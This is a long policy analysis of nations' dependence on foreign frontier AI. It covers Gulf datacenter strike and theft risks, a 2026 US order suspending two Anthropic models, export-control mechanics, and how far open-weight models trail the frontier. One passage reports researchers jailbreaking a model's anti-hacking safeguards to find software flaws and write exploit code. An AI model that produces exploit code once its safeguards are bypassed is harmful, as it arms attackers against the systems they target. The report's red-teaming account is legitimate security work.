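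The war changed the design of the campus more than the companies' plans to use it. Six people told Reuters that under revised plans the first phase would go ahead with extra protection, while the remaining 4 gigawatts would probably be split among several sites across the country. Officials were considering air defences, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, with the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI reported "good progress". *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) quotes a speaker at a June forum who predicted that major companies "aren't going to walk away". By December, none of the campus's American partners had publicly withdrawn.

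### What a developer could keep at home

Splitting the campus across several sites makes it harder to destroy but less suitable for training, as with Europe's gigafactories. Serving customers is easier to divide, because each site can hold its own copy of the model and answer requests separately. This difference between training and serving matters for the risk of theft as well as the risk of missile attack.

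Training exposes the most because the site holds the newest model, often before anyone has added safeguards, along with the code and methods used to make it. A later RAND report on protecting these methods finds them much harder to contain than weights, because they are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A thief who learns the methods can make the next model, rather than only use the one whose weights were copied. If a missile hits the site, the developer can resume training from the last saved copy, provided that copy is stored elsewhere and another cluster of the same size is free.

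A developer can easily store the master copy of a model in a small, well-guarded room at home, at almost no cost. But serving the model from a foreign site always puts a working copy within the host's reach, along with the questions customers send. Serving it abroad need not expose the training methods, and an outage at the foreign site does not destroy the model.

| Activity | What a thief at the site could get | What a strike would cost | Price of keeping it at home |
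|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Unreleased weights, code and methods | Work since the last saved copy, and the cluster | A large block of power in one place |
| Storing master copies | Weights | Nothing, if other copies exist | Almost nothing |
| Serving users | Weights of the models in use, and customers' data | Service, until other sites take over | Less total capacity and slightly slower answers |

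Distance from users matters little for most AI services, although the Commerce Department emphasises that the campus is within 3,200 kilometres of nearly half the world's people. Light in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a question sent from Abu Dhabi to Virginia, some 11,000 kilometres away, needs at least 0.11 seconds for the round trip. A user 3,200 kilometres from the campus would need at least 0.03 seconds. Someone waiting ten seconds for a drafted letter would not notice the difference, but an AI agent that made 100 round trips in a row would take about eight seconds longer using Virginia.

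The main drawback of serving customers from home is that it uses capacity that could go to training. Suppose a developer has 1 gigawatt in the United States and uses half for training and half for customers. If it moved all its serving to Abu Dhabi, it could double its training at home without sending an unreleased model abroad. Alternatively, it could keep its newest model at home and serve only older ones from the Gulf, ideally models that open-weight rivals have already matched, so that a thief would gain little. Emirati customers could still use the newest model by cable. The host would then get less than Ellison has promised, because the most advanced models would not run there and an American order could cut off access to them.

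The figures from Phillips-Robins and colleagues give a rough test of whether building abroad is worthwhile. If staying in the United States means waiting an extra year, the developer loses about 5.5 per cent of the site's lifetime value, so going abroad is worthwhile only if it adds less than a 5.5 per cent chance of losing the site entirely. If building in the Gulf saves just two months, the limit falls below 1 per cent, and after Amazon's losses in 2026 it is hard to believe that the added risk is that low for a building next to Al Dhafra. Germany would be safer, but building there would take 20 months longer than in the Emirates and cost about 9 per cent of the site's lifetime value.

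The developer may face better odds than this, because G42 would bear much of the loss if a missile destroyed the buildings. The sum also leaves out the harm from stolen model weights, much of which would fall on the people the thieves went on to attack. OpenAI has little commercial reason to count that harm in full, so the American government has good reason to decide which models may leave the country and to write its decision into the chip licences.

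## How access to a foreign model can be withdrawn

Before the shutdown of June 2026, Anthropic had been planning to offer Mythos, its restricted cybersecurity model, to more organisations abroad. On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards meant to prevent its use for hacking. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

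### Nineteen days in June

Anthropic received the order three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company was instructed to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to RUSI, the order came in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. In the House of Lords, one member complained that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

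The order applied by nationality, so it covered a Korean engineer in California but not an American in Seoul. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on the spot, and an internet address shows only a user's rough location. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and hosts its models. The researchers had used a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Since Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, only the safeguards kept the public from using a system that Anthropic considered better at hacking than any other. Officials had some reason to suspect that a gap found so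 soon after launch was not the only one.

Anthropic objected to the evidence and to the process. It said officials had described only a narrow jailbreak, and only verbally. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit. If that is right, the order took very little away from attackers. These were Anthropic's own tests of its own product, but its complaint about the process doesn't depend on them. The company accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that requires a transparent procedure and technical evidence.

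On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to trusted American organisations, more than 100 according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Leicht's point that foreigners fared no worse than Americans was therefore true for only the first two weeks. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos for its partners abroad.

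Fable had also changed while it was unavailable. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming and passes them to Opus 4.8. A developer who had tested Fable on 10 June would have needed to test it again in July. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most powerful new models, along with computing power to test them.

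### How an export rule reached a running service

Under American export rules, a company normally checks its product and the buyer's country against a published list to see whether it needs a licence. But the Commerce Department can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that a particular product now needs one. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation, and the law leaves the company little room to challenge it in court. In August 2022 the department used such a letter to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China.

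The digital agency Digital Applied (2026) identified the June order as another "is-informed" restriction. This fits Woodward and Rogoyski's account, in which Anthropic had to obtain a licence before providing either model to any foreign person. Anthropic could formally have applied for licences, but in practice it could not have done so for millions of users on a Friday evening.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The Biden administration had come close in January 2025 with a rule that would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. Even that rule concerned weights, whereas Fable's users received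 only the model's answers. The Commerce Department had also advised since 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not in itself an export.

A licence requirement is much easier to apply to chips than to a hosted model. A shipment of chips has one buyer and one address, and customs officers can stop it at the border. Each request to a hosted model may come from a different person, often through another company's software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that a sales tool or an automated agent may pass requests to a restricted model without its users knowing. US export rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"), so an American hospital that employs a Korean doctor could have a compliance problem.

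Such an order locks fewer engineers at American laboratories out of their own models than *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) claims. The paper says most would be locked out, because up to 70 per cent of technical staff are foreign-born. But many foreign-born engineers have become citizens, and export rules normally treat permanent residents as they treat citizens.

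The effect on the Seoul company would have depended on a small technical choice. If its software automatically used Anthropic's newest model, the discharge letters would have stopped on Saturday morning, but if the software specified Opus 4.8, they would have continued as before.

### GPT-5.6 and the British testers

The US government moved to restrict a second company while it was still dealing with the first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

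OpenAI agreed but complained publicly. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* quotes the company as saying that the arrangement keeps the best tools from those "who need them", including cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step towards wider release. The Commerce Department cleared the model for public use on 9 July, after twelve days, according to *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (informationmatters, 2026).

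The delay to GPT-5.6 did much less harm than the suspension of Fable, because no one had yet built anything on the model. But OpenAI held it back at the White House's request, without a formal order. An executive order of 2 June had asked companies to submit advanced models for review 30 days before release, and promised that this voluntary process would not become a licensing regime. According to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, officials had not yet set up the review, and companies were unsure which agency was in charge. The scope of an informal request is harder for a foreign customer to establish than that of a licence requirement, because there is very little text for a lawyer to interpret.

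Britain also lost some of its access to models for safety testing in September. Its AI Security Institute had tested Fable and Mythos before their release in June, and a minister told the Lords that only a handful of organisations had such access. On 9 September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. Two weeks later, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British testers saw them. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

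British companies could still buy the models. But early testing was Britain's best chance to learn about the models it was about to depend on, and the institute could do this testing only as long as the developers and the US government agreed.

### Whether June was an aberration

A shutdown quite like the one in June may not happen again. It hit American customers as well as foreign ones, which gave Washington a reason to end it quickly. Government testers should now see the most powerful models earlier, so they can delay a faulty one instead of recalling it. Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. No such scale existed in June, when the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the flaw mattered.

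After the emergency ended, the government kept its role in deciding who gets new models. In mid-July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cited a source who expected a new government programme, Gold Eagle, to put the White House in charge of approving which companies could use the models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that only participating companies would receive the details of the review process that followed, so allied governments would have to guess at the rules. The September request about the British testers came almost three months after Fable's return.

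The law firm Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals. Once suppliers can reliably tell these users from Americans, an order can cut off only the foreign nationals, and there will be much less domestic pressure to lift it. Sudden worldwide shutdowns may therefore stay rare, while delays and restrictions on foreigners alone become common. A single case is too little evidence to estimate how likely either is in a given year.

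### What the loss cost

For most users, the suspension meant going back to the models they had used earlier the same week. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few companies could have built much on it. The harm would have been greater if the order had covered a two-year-old model that thousands of hospitals and banks had built software on.

Graylin and Rosenwasser say the order caused a loss of trust that will be difficult to repair, but this is hard to test. They describe two model releases as responses to the order. The Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, the day after it, and Rio de Janeiro's city government soon published one based on Qwen. But models take longer than that to train, so the order can only have affected when they were released and how they were advertised. Evidence that customers had moved their work to these models would be more convincing.

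The political effect in Britain is clearer. The Next Web reported that Washington had refused the government's request for an exemption, though this is disputed. On 7 July the House of Commons technology committee warned that Britain could have its access to AI "cut off at the whim of its partners". The committee wants the government to decide where Britain must own a capability and where access through a partner is enough, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

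The government responded in October with new funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the spending as a way to cut dependence on other countries, and lists an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund. The same package includes a biosecurity laboratory that will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory could make little use of those credits during a suspension like the one in June.

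Staff at the International Monetary Fund produced the most detailed estimate of what losing good access to foreign AI would cost Britain. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026) models British companies that adopt AI only when it saves them more than it costs. With normal access, AI raises national output by 3.26 per cent after five years. If foreign AI costs 25 per cent more to adopt, many companies don't adopt it and the gain shrinks to 0.54 per cent. The difference is about £82 billion a year. A British alternative that delivers 90 per cent of the benefit would recover roughly £40 billion of that.

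These figures describe a price rise that lasts for years, so they are little help in estimating the harm from a 19-day outage. They also measure growth that Britain would miss, not a fall from today's output. The results depend heavily on the two percentages. Bellon and colleagues call 90 per cent conservative, but they also cite a DeepSeek model that scores only about 74 per cent as high as the frontier on one broad index. If the best available substitute were that much weaker, fewer companies would adopt it and it would recover less of the lost growth. Still, the estimate shows that a supplier, or its government, could do great damage by raising prices alone.

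### When the supplier decides

Companies also withhold models without an order from Washington. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* describes Britain's access as dependent on commercial relationships that the other side can change or end. Some suppliers exclude customers because of who owns them. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by firms from China or other unsupported countries, wherever the companies operate. The Seoul company could therefore lose access to Claude if it sold a majority stake to a Chinese investor.

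Other restrictions come from the laws where the customer is based. OpenAI blocked Italian users for four weeks in spring 2023, longer than Fable's outage, after Italy's data-protection authority ordered it to stop processing their data. A regional ban can apply even to a downloadable model. In 2024 Meta released versions of Llama that could interpret images, but the licence excluded companies based in the European Union. Meta blamed the unpredictability of European regulation.

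A supplier may also hold back a model because it thinks the model is dangerous. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Customers keep the models they have, and the pause applies to Americans as well as foreigners, but it harms anyone whose plans depended on the next version. A hospital supplier that had postponed its drug-combination check until a better model arrived, for example, would have to wait without knowing for how long. A promise of equal access would not help, because nobody outside a restricted group would have the model.

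### The Pentagon's quarrel with its own supplier

The United States has legal authority over its AI companies, yet its armed forces also worry about what a supplier might do. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a company out of defence work.

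A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Seoul company has the same worry about hosted access, but in this case the customer was the world's most powerful military, buying from a domestic supplier.

The case is weaker evidence of real alarm than it first appears, because the Pentagon may only have wanted to punish a supplier that set conditions. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Still, NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum that advises American security agencies to use several suppliers, suggests a wider concern.

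The dispute matters for countries that hope to secure their access by relying on a national company. A British ministry with a single British supplier could face the same refusal, or an outage if the supplier failed. The ministry would have better remedies, since Parliament can change the law that governs the company, but it would still need a second model.

### What an outage does to the average

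A simple calculation shows how much an interruption matters. Suppose that the American model is worth 1 unit a day to the Seoul company and a fallback model is worth 0.8. Access fails for 19 days every year, as long as Fable was unavailable, and the company switches to the fallback at once. Its average over the year is:

(346 × 1 + 19 × 0.8) ÷ 365 = 0.99

Using the fallback all year would give the company 0.8. Renting the better model would average 0.95, even with no fallback during interruptions. On these numbers, the company should rent the better model and accept the interruptions.

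That conclusion is weaker if switching is slow, especially if access never returns. A renter that needed six months to switch, as DoorDash would for one of its Chinese models, would lose about 146 units that it would have had by using the fallback all along. The better model provides an extra 0.2 units a day, or 73 a year, so the renter would need two years of good service before the cut-off to make up the loss.

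The timing of an interruption can matter more than its length. Suppose the 19 days fall during a wave of cyberattacks, when each day's work matters ten times as much as usual. The table gives each strategy's yearly result as a share of what the best model would deliver without interruption.

| Strategy | Outage at an ordinary time | Outage in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Rent, with a fallback ready at once | 0.99 | 0.93 |
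| Rent, with ten days needed to switch | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Rent, with no fallback | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Use the weaker model all year | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A company that loses access during a crisis and has no fallback does worse than one that used the weaker model all year if crisis days matter more than about 4.6 times as much as ordinary ones. Losing access during a crisis is quite plausible, because a government that restricts models on security grounds is most likely to act when it fears that attackers are using one. That is also when hospitals and banks most need help defending themselves.

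The fallback may be worth far less than 0.8 against attackers with a better model. That is a reason to improve it, but not to use it all year, because a company that used it every day would have the same tool against those attackers. Everyday users do have more practice with it, but a renter can get much of that practice by sending one day's work a month to the fallback, which loses 2.4 units a year. In the crisis example, cutting the switching time from ten days to zero gains 80 units.

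## How far downloadable and national models trail the frontier

The outage calculation assumed that the Seoul company's fallback is worth 0.8 of the best model. Whether that is realistic depends on which fallback the company is willing to use. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the best downloadable model, which is Chinese, was three months behind the best public American model. The best American downloadable model was six months behind. France's Mistral was well over a year behind in scores from the summer. These figures are uncertain, because two measurements of the same model's lag can differ by a factor of four.

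### Gap and lag

If the company lost its American model tomorrow, how much worse its letters got would depend on the capability gap, the difference between two models' scores on the same day. How soon it could download an equally good model would depend on the capability lag, the time between a frontier model reaching a score and another model matching it.

A short lag can hide a large gap when progress is fast. Mozilla shows this with data from METR, an American organisation that measures models by the length of the tasks they can finish. METR times human experts on each task, and a model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In September Mozilla estimated that open models trailed by 4.4 months and that the time horizon of closed models doubled every 5.5 months. The best closed model could therefore handle tasks longer by a factor of:

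2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

If the time horizon doubled every two months, the same lag would mean tasks 4.6 times as long.

Mozilla concludes that the choice of model matters mainly for tasks of eight to twelve hours, because both models can do shorter ones and neither can do longer ones. But the choice also matters for shorter tasks, because a model with an eight-hour horizon still fails at some four-hour tasks and a stronger model fails at fewer of them.

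The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures general ability by combining dozens of tests. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason step by step before answering. Models without this ability had gained 6 points a year. A four-month lag therefore used to mean a gap of 2 points and now means nearly 5. Between November 2025 and April 2026, when the frontier was rising at about 20 points a year, it meant almost 7. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index began.

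Gap and lag also change at different times. The gap jumps on the day an American company releases a much better model, then stays the same until the next release. The lag grows by one day each day throughout that period. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, though neither it nor the model it had matched had changed.

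Most published lags measure how long ago the frontier had the score that the trailing model has now, as the blogger scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. A company that has just lost access to its model needs an estimate of how long the trailing models will take to reach today's frontier. In July, scaling01 extended the trend lines and expected Chinese models to match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it.

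Downloadable models seem to have taken about seven months to match Mythos Preview. According to scaling01, Mythos Preview was roughly as capable as Fable 5, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, scored higher than Fable 5 on the scale Raschka used. The comparison is rough because that scale differs from the one behind the forecast.

Cloutier and colleagues measured how long downloadable models took to pass two frontier models. Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six. They argue that this lag halves with each generation of models, but the pattern rests on only three generations and on treating Opus 4.5 as the start of the latest one. If GPT-5.2 were the start instead, the lag would have fallen by less than a third from the previous generation's 8.5 months.

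The Seoul company should therefore expect to wait about five to seven months, if Chinese developers keep publishing their weights. After that, its discharge letters should be about as good as before, because writing them, unlike cyber defence, does not get harder with time.

### How a score becomes a chance of success

Points on an index tell a hospital supplier little about how often a model will get something wrong. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, uses a scale that is easier to interpret. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, CAISI (2026) adapted item response theory, a method for comparing students who answer exam questions of varying difficulty. Here the students are AI models and the questions are test tasks. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance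 that the model solves the task is the logistic function of the difference between them:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is one half. That chance approaches one as ability rises above difficulty and zero as ability falls below it. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

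In this statistical model, an AI model's odds of success on a task (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the AI model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. Dividing one AI model's odds by another's on the same task cancels out the difficulty, so a given gap in ability multiplies the odds by the same amount on easy and hard tasks.

CAISI stretches the scale so that every 200 points triple the odds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, a gap of 460 points:

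3^(460 ÷ 200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are therefore about 12.5 times DeepSeek V4's. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time (odds of 1 to 1), GPT-5.5 has odds of 12.5 to 1, or a 93 per cent chance. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true multiple could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 16.

| DeepSeek V4's chance of success | GPT-5.5's chance of success | Failures per 1,000 attempts, DeepSeek V4 | Failures per 1,000 attempts, GPT-5.5 |
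|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 900 | 418 |
| 50% | 93% | 500 | 74 |
| 78% | 98% | 220 | 22 |
| 90% | 99.1% | 100 | 9 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 10 | 0.8 |

If the company values a model by the share of tasks it gets right, the third row matches the fallback worth 0.8 in the outage example. On easier tasks both models nearly always succeed, so by that measure the fallback is worth almost as much as the best model. But the relative difference in failures is greatest on those tasks, and failures are what matter when checking for dangerous drug combinations. The company originally worried that the other models missed twice as many dangerous combinations as the American one. When misses are rare, a gap of only about 126 points on CAISI's scale would produce that difference.

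None of CAISI's tests involves prescriptions, though, so the company would have to run its own. Even on CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4's overall results look closer to GPT-5.5's than the table suggests. GPT-5.5's overall odds of success were at most about five times DeepSeek V4's on every test except a mathematics contest, where GPT-5.5 scored 100 per cent. One reason is that each test includes tasks that both models solve and tasks that neither can, which brings their average scores closer.

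A single ability figure cannot describe a model that is strong in some subjects and weak in others. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 tied at 96 per cent on one mathematics contest, but GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent at rewriting programs in another language and DeepSeek V4 scored 44 per cent.

### Why the estimates disagree

Models reach top marks on most tests within months or years, so researchers cannot use one test to follow progress for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way around this by placing models and tests on a single scale, even if the models never took the same tests. The ECI works this way, and so does the Progress Index that Raschka used, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*. For each open model, Raschka looked back from the day its weights came out to the first day a public closed model had scored as high.

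| Study | Date | Comparison | Lag | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open models with the frontier | 3 months | 7 ECI points |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 with the American frontier | 8 months | 460 CAISI points |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open models since January with closed frontier models | 4 months | 8 ECI points |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 with the American frontier | 4.4–5.3 months | About 4.5 ECI points |
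| Mozilla | September 2026 | Time horizons of open and closed models | 4.4 months | Tasks 1.74 times as long |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Fable 5.2 | 93 days | 31 Progress Index points |

The two results from May 2026 conflict less than they seem to. CAISI measured one model, while Epoch AI averaged the best open models over several months. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek V4 a score of 149.2, a level that GPT-5 had passed eight and a half months earlier, so the two organisations agree about that model. But Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.6, released four days before DeepSeek V4, nearly two points higher, which puts it about five months behind the frontier. The two models' error ranges overlap, so it is uncertain which was better. When the frontier moves in steps, a small difference in score can change the measured lag by several months.

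Comparing countries is also different from comparing open and closed models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. That average includes closed Chinese models and covers a longer period, in which Meta's Llama models were often among the best downloadable models.

A model's estimated lag can be several times longer on one set of tests than on another. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, scaling01 put Kimi K3 about 1.5 months behind the frontier, compared with four to five months on the ECI. Coding and the use of software tools make up 58 per cent of the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 is good at both. It did much worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it trailed an American model that was already seven months old. A company that wants help with programming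 may reasonably trust the shorter estimate, but one with an unusual task has more reason to trust the longer one.

Developers can also choose which test results they report. Moonshot published results from 35 tests for Kimi K3, but none covered long documents, cybersecurity or advanced mathematics. DeepSeek's own tests put V4 about two months behind the frontier. CAISI put it eight months behind, using nine tests, two of which had questions that were not public. As part of the US government, CAISI has some interest in American models looking strong. But its estimate deserves more weight than DeepSeek's because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

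Private questions help because developers can train a model on exercises that closely resemble a public test. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, thinks the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on test scores than their American rivals do, though he considers their models strong. He expects open models to struggle most in fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where suitable training data is harder to get than computer code. A hospital supplier should therefore be wary of scores that come mainly from programming tests. The ECI includes some scores that developers report themselves, but Epoch AI lists mostly older tests in that category, so these scores probably have little effect on recent comparisons.

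Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own selection of tests, but they still preferred Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to the limits of testing. Open models trail by longer on hacking than on general ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates the hacking lag with a version of the ECI specific to that skill.

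The true lag is longer than any of these measurements because laboratories use models internally before releasing them. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees were using Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, 105 days before Fable 5 went on general sale. A similar delay today would roughly double Raschka's three-month lag. The extra lag matters to a government judging what a laboratory could do in secret, but not to the Seoul company, which can't buy an unreleased model.

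Percentages are the least useful way to express the gap. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) says Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. A percentage depends on where the scale starts, and these scales start at arbitrary points. DeepSeek V4 scores 6 per cent below GPT-5.5 on the ECI but 37 per cent below it on CAISI's scale.

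### What avoiding Chinese models costs

A developer in a democracy that distrusts Chinese weights can download an American model or one from another democracy. Epoch AI's scores cover all three groups, and at the end of July 2026 Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5.

| Group | Best-scoring model | ECI score | Gap to Fable 5 | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese open weights | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5 points | 5 months |
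| American open weights | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 12 points | 10 months |
| Other democracies | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 20 points | 19 months |

Inkling-Small, from the American start-up Thinking Machines, scored about 7 points below Kimi K3 and was about five months further behind the frontier. If 5 points still match a doubling of METR's time horizon, Kimi K3 could handle tasks about 2.7 times as long as Inkling-Small could. The Mistral model scored another 8 points lower, about level with OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. The Mistral score has a wide error range, but even at the top of that range the model would have been 15 months behind the frontier.

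Developers probably gave up less capability by avoiding Chinese models in December than in July. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. Raschka gives it a score of 323 on the Progress Index, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, and 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5 had reached Ergo's level 177 days before 3 December, which puts Ergo 84 days further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The July and December comparisons use different scales, so the improvement is hard to measure precisely.

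The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China had concluded in November that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market wanted. Ergo weakens their conclusion about performance. It may also be easier to run than Kimi K3. At half a byte for each of its 1.1 trillion parameters, its weights need about 0.55 terabytes, well under half of Kimi K3's requirement. An eight-chip server could hold them with 1.75 terabytes left for the text of many simultaneous users.

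Even Chinese models are not always cheaper than American models of similar ability. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a hosted American model, DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests. Across the tests, it ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

For the Seoul company, the extra 84 days might be a small sacrifice to avoid Chinese weights. But it would make that sacrifice again with each generation, and only Amazon can decide whether to publish the next Ergo. A few months earlier, avoiding Chinese weights would have meant using a considerably weaker American model.

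Developers who refuse both Chinese and American weights give up much more capability. Mistral has since released Mistral Large 4, which scored 26.0 out of 100 on version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to Raschka (2026). It did best on office work, with 40.6, and worst on science, with 13.0, so a ministry that needs help with documents would lose less by choosing Mistral than a laboratory that needs help with research. These scores can't be converted into a lag on the Progress Index, and they can't be compared with scores from earlier versions of the Intelligence Index because the tests have changed.

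Mistral has years of practice and paying customers, yet its summer score was 15 points below Kimi K3's, which also gives some idea of the task facing national programmes. Korea's A.X K1 or Switzerland's Apertus could be better or worse than Mistral at a particular job, especially in their own languages. But Mistral's result fits CNAS's judgement that models trained from scratch under national programmes lag far behind the frontier. A government that wants a fallback for general use would get a stronger one, more cheaply, by storing Ergo or a Kimi model. The main reasons to train one at home are therefore to build expertise and to have a model whose history is known.

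### Carnegie's four scenarios

The value of each fallback also depends on how AI develops. In scenarios for the Carnegie Endowment, Winter-Levy and two colleagues combine the speed of progress at the frontier with the "frontier premium", their term for the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives.

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
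| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. Large amounts of computing power bring dramatic gains, the leading laboratories block distillation and keep their methods secret, and the United States stays ahead in chips. The US government would then have the means and a motive to restrict the best models. Middle powers would need something that makes cutting them off harmful to the United States, such as an essential place in the supply chain.

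If AI progressed slowly and frontier models were much more useful than the alternatives, access to them would still matter, but a country would have more time to negotiate it or build its own models. If frontier models were only slightly more useful, almost anyone could get good AI, and countries would compete mainly on how well they used it. Fast progress would make using AI well harder, because a hospital or factory would have to keep changing its work to suit new models.

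The measurements from 2026 most resemble Transform or Die. Frontier capability is rising more than twice as fast as it did before step-by-step reasoning models, and the best downloadable model is about three months behind. Several conditions for Chokepoint World are missing. American companies still accuse Chinese developers of distillation, and Lambert describes leading laboratories paying huge sums for new training exercises that their followers later buy at a steep discount. If American companies stopped the copying and tighter chip controls held back Chinese training, the premium could grow quickly.

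Winter-Levy and colleagues expect the world to move between scenarios. They say the two variables are linked, because heavy spending on computing power could both speed up progress and widen the leader's advantage. They recommend finding leverage in the supply chain because it helps in almost every scenario. The measured gap to the frontier depends on which alternatives a buyer will accept. It is about three months for a company that can use Kimi K3.1 Pro and about six for one that uses Ergo. A defence ministry that rules out both Chinese and American weights and relies on Mistral already faces something close to Chokepoint World.

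## Which uses suffer most from a weaker model

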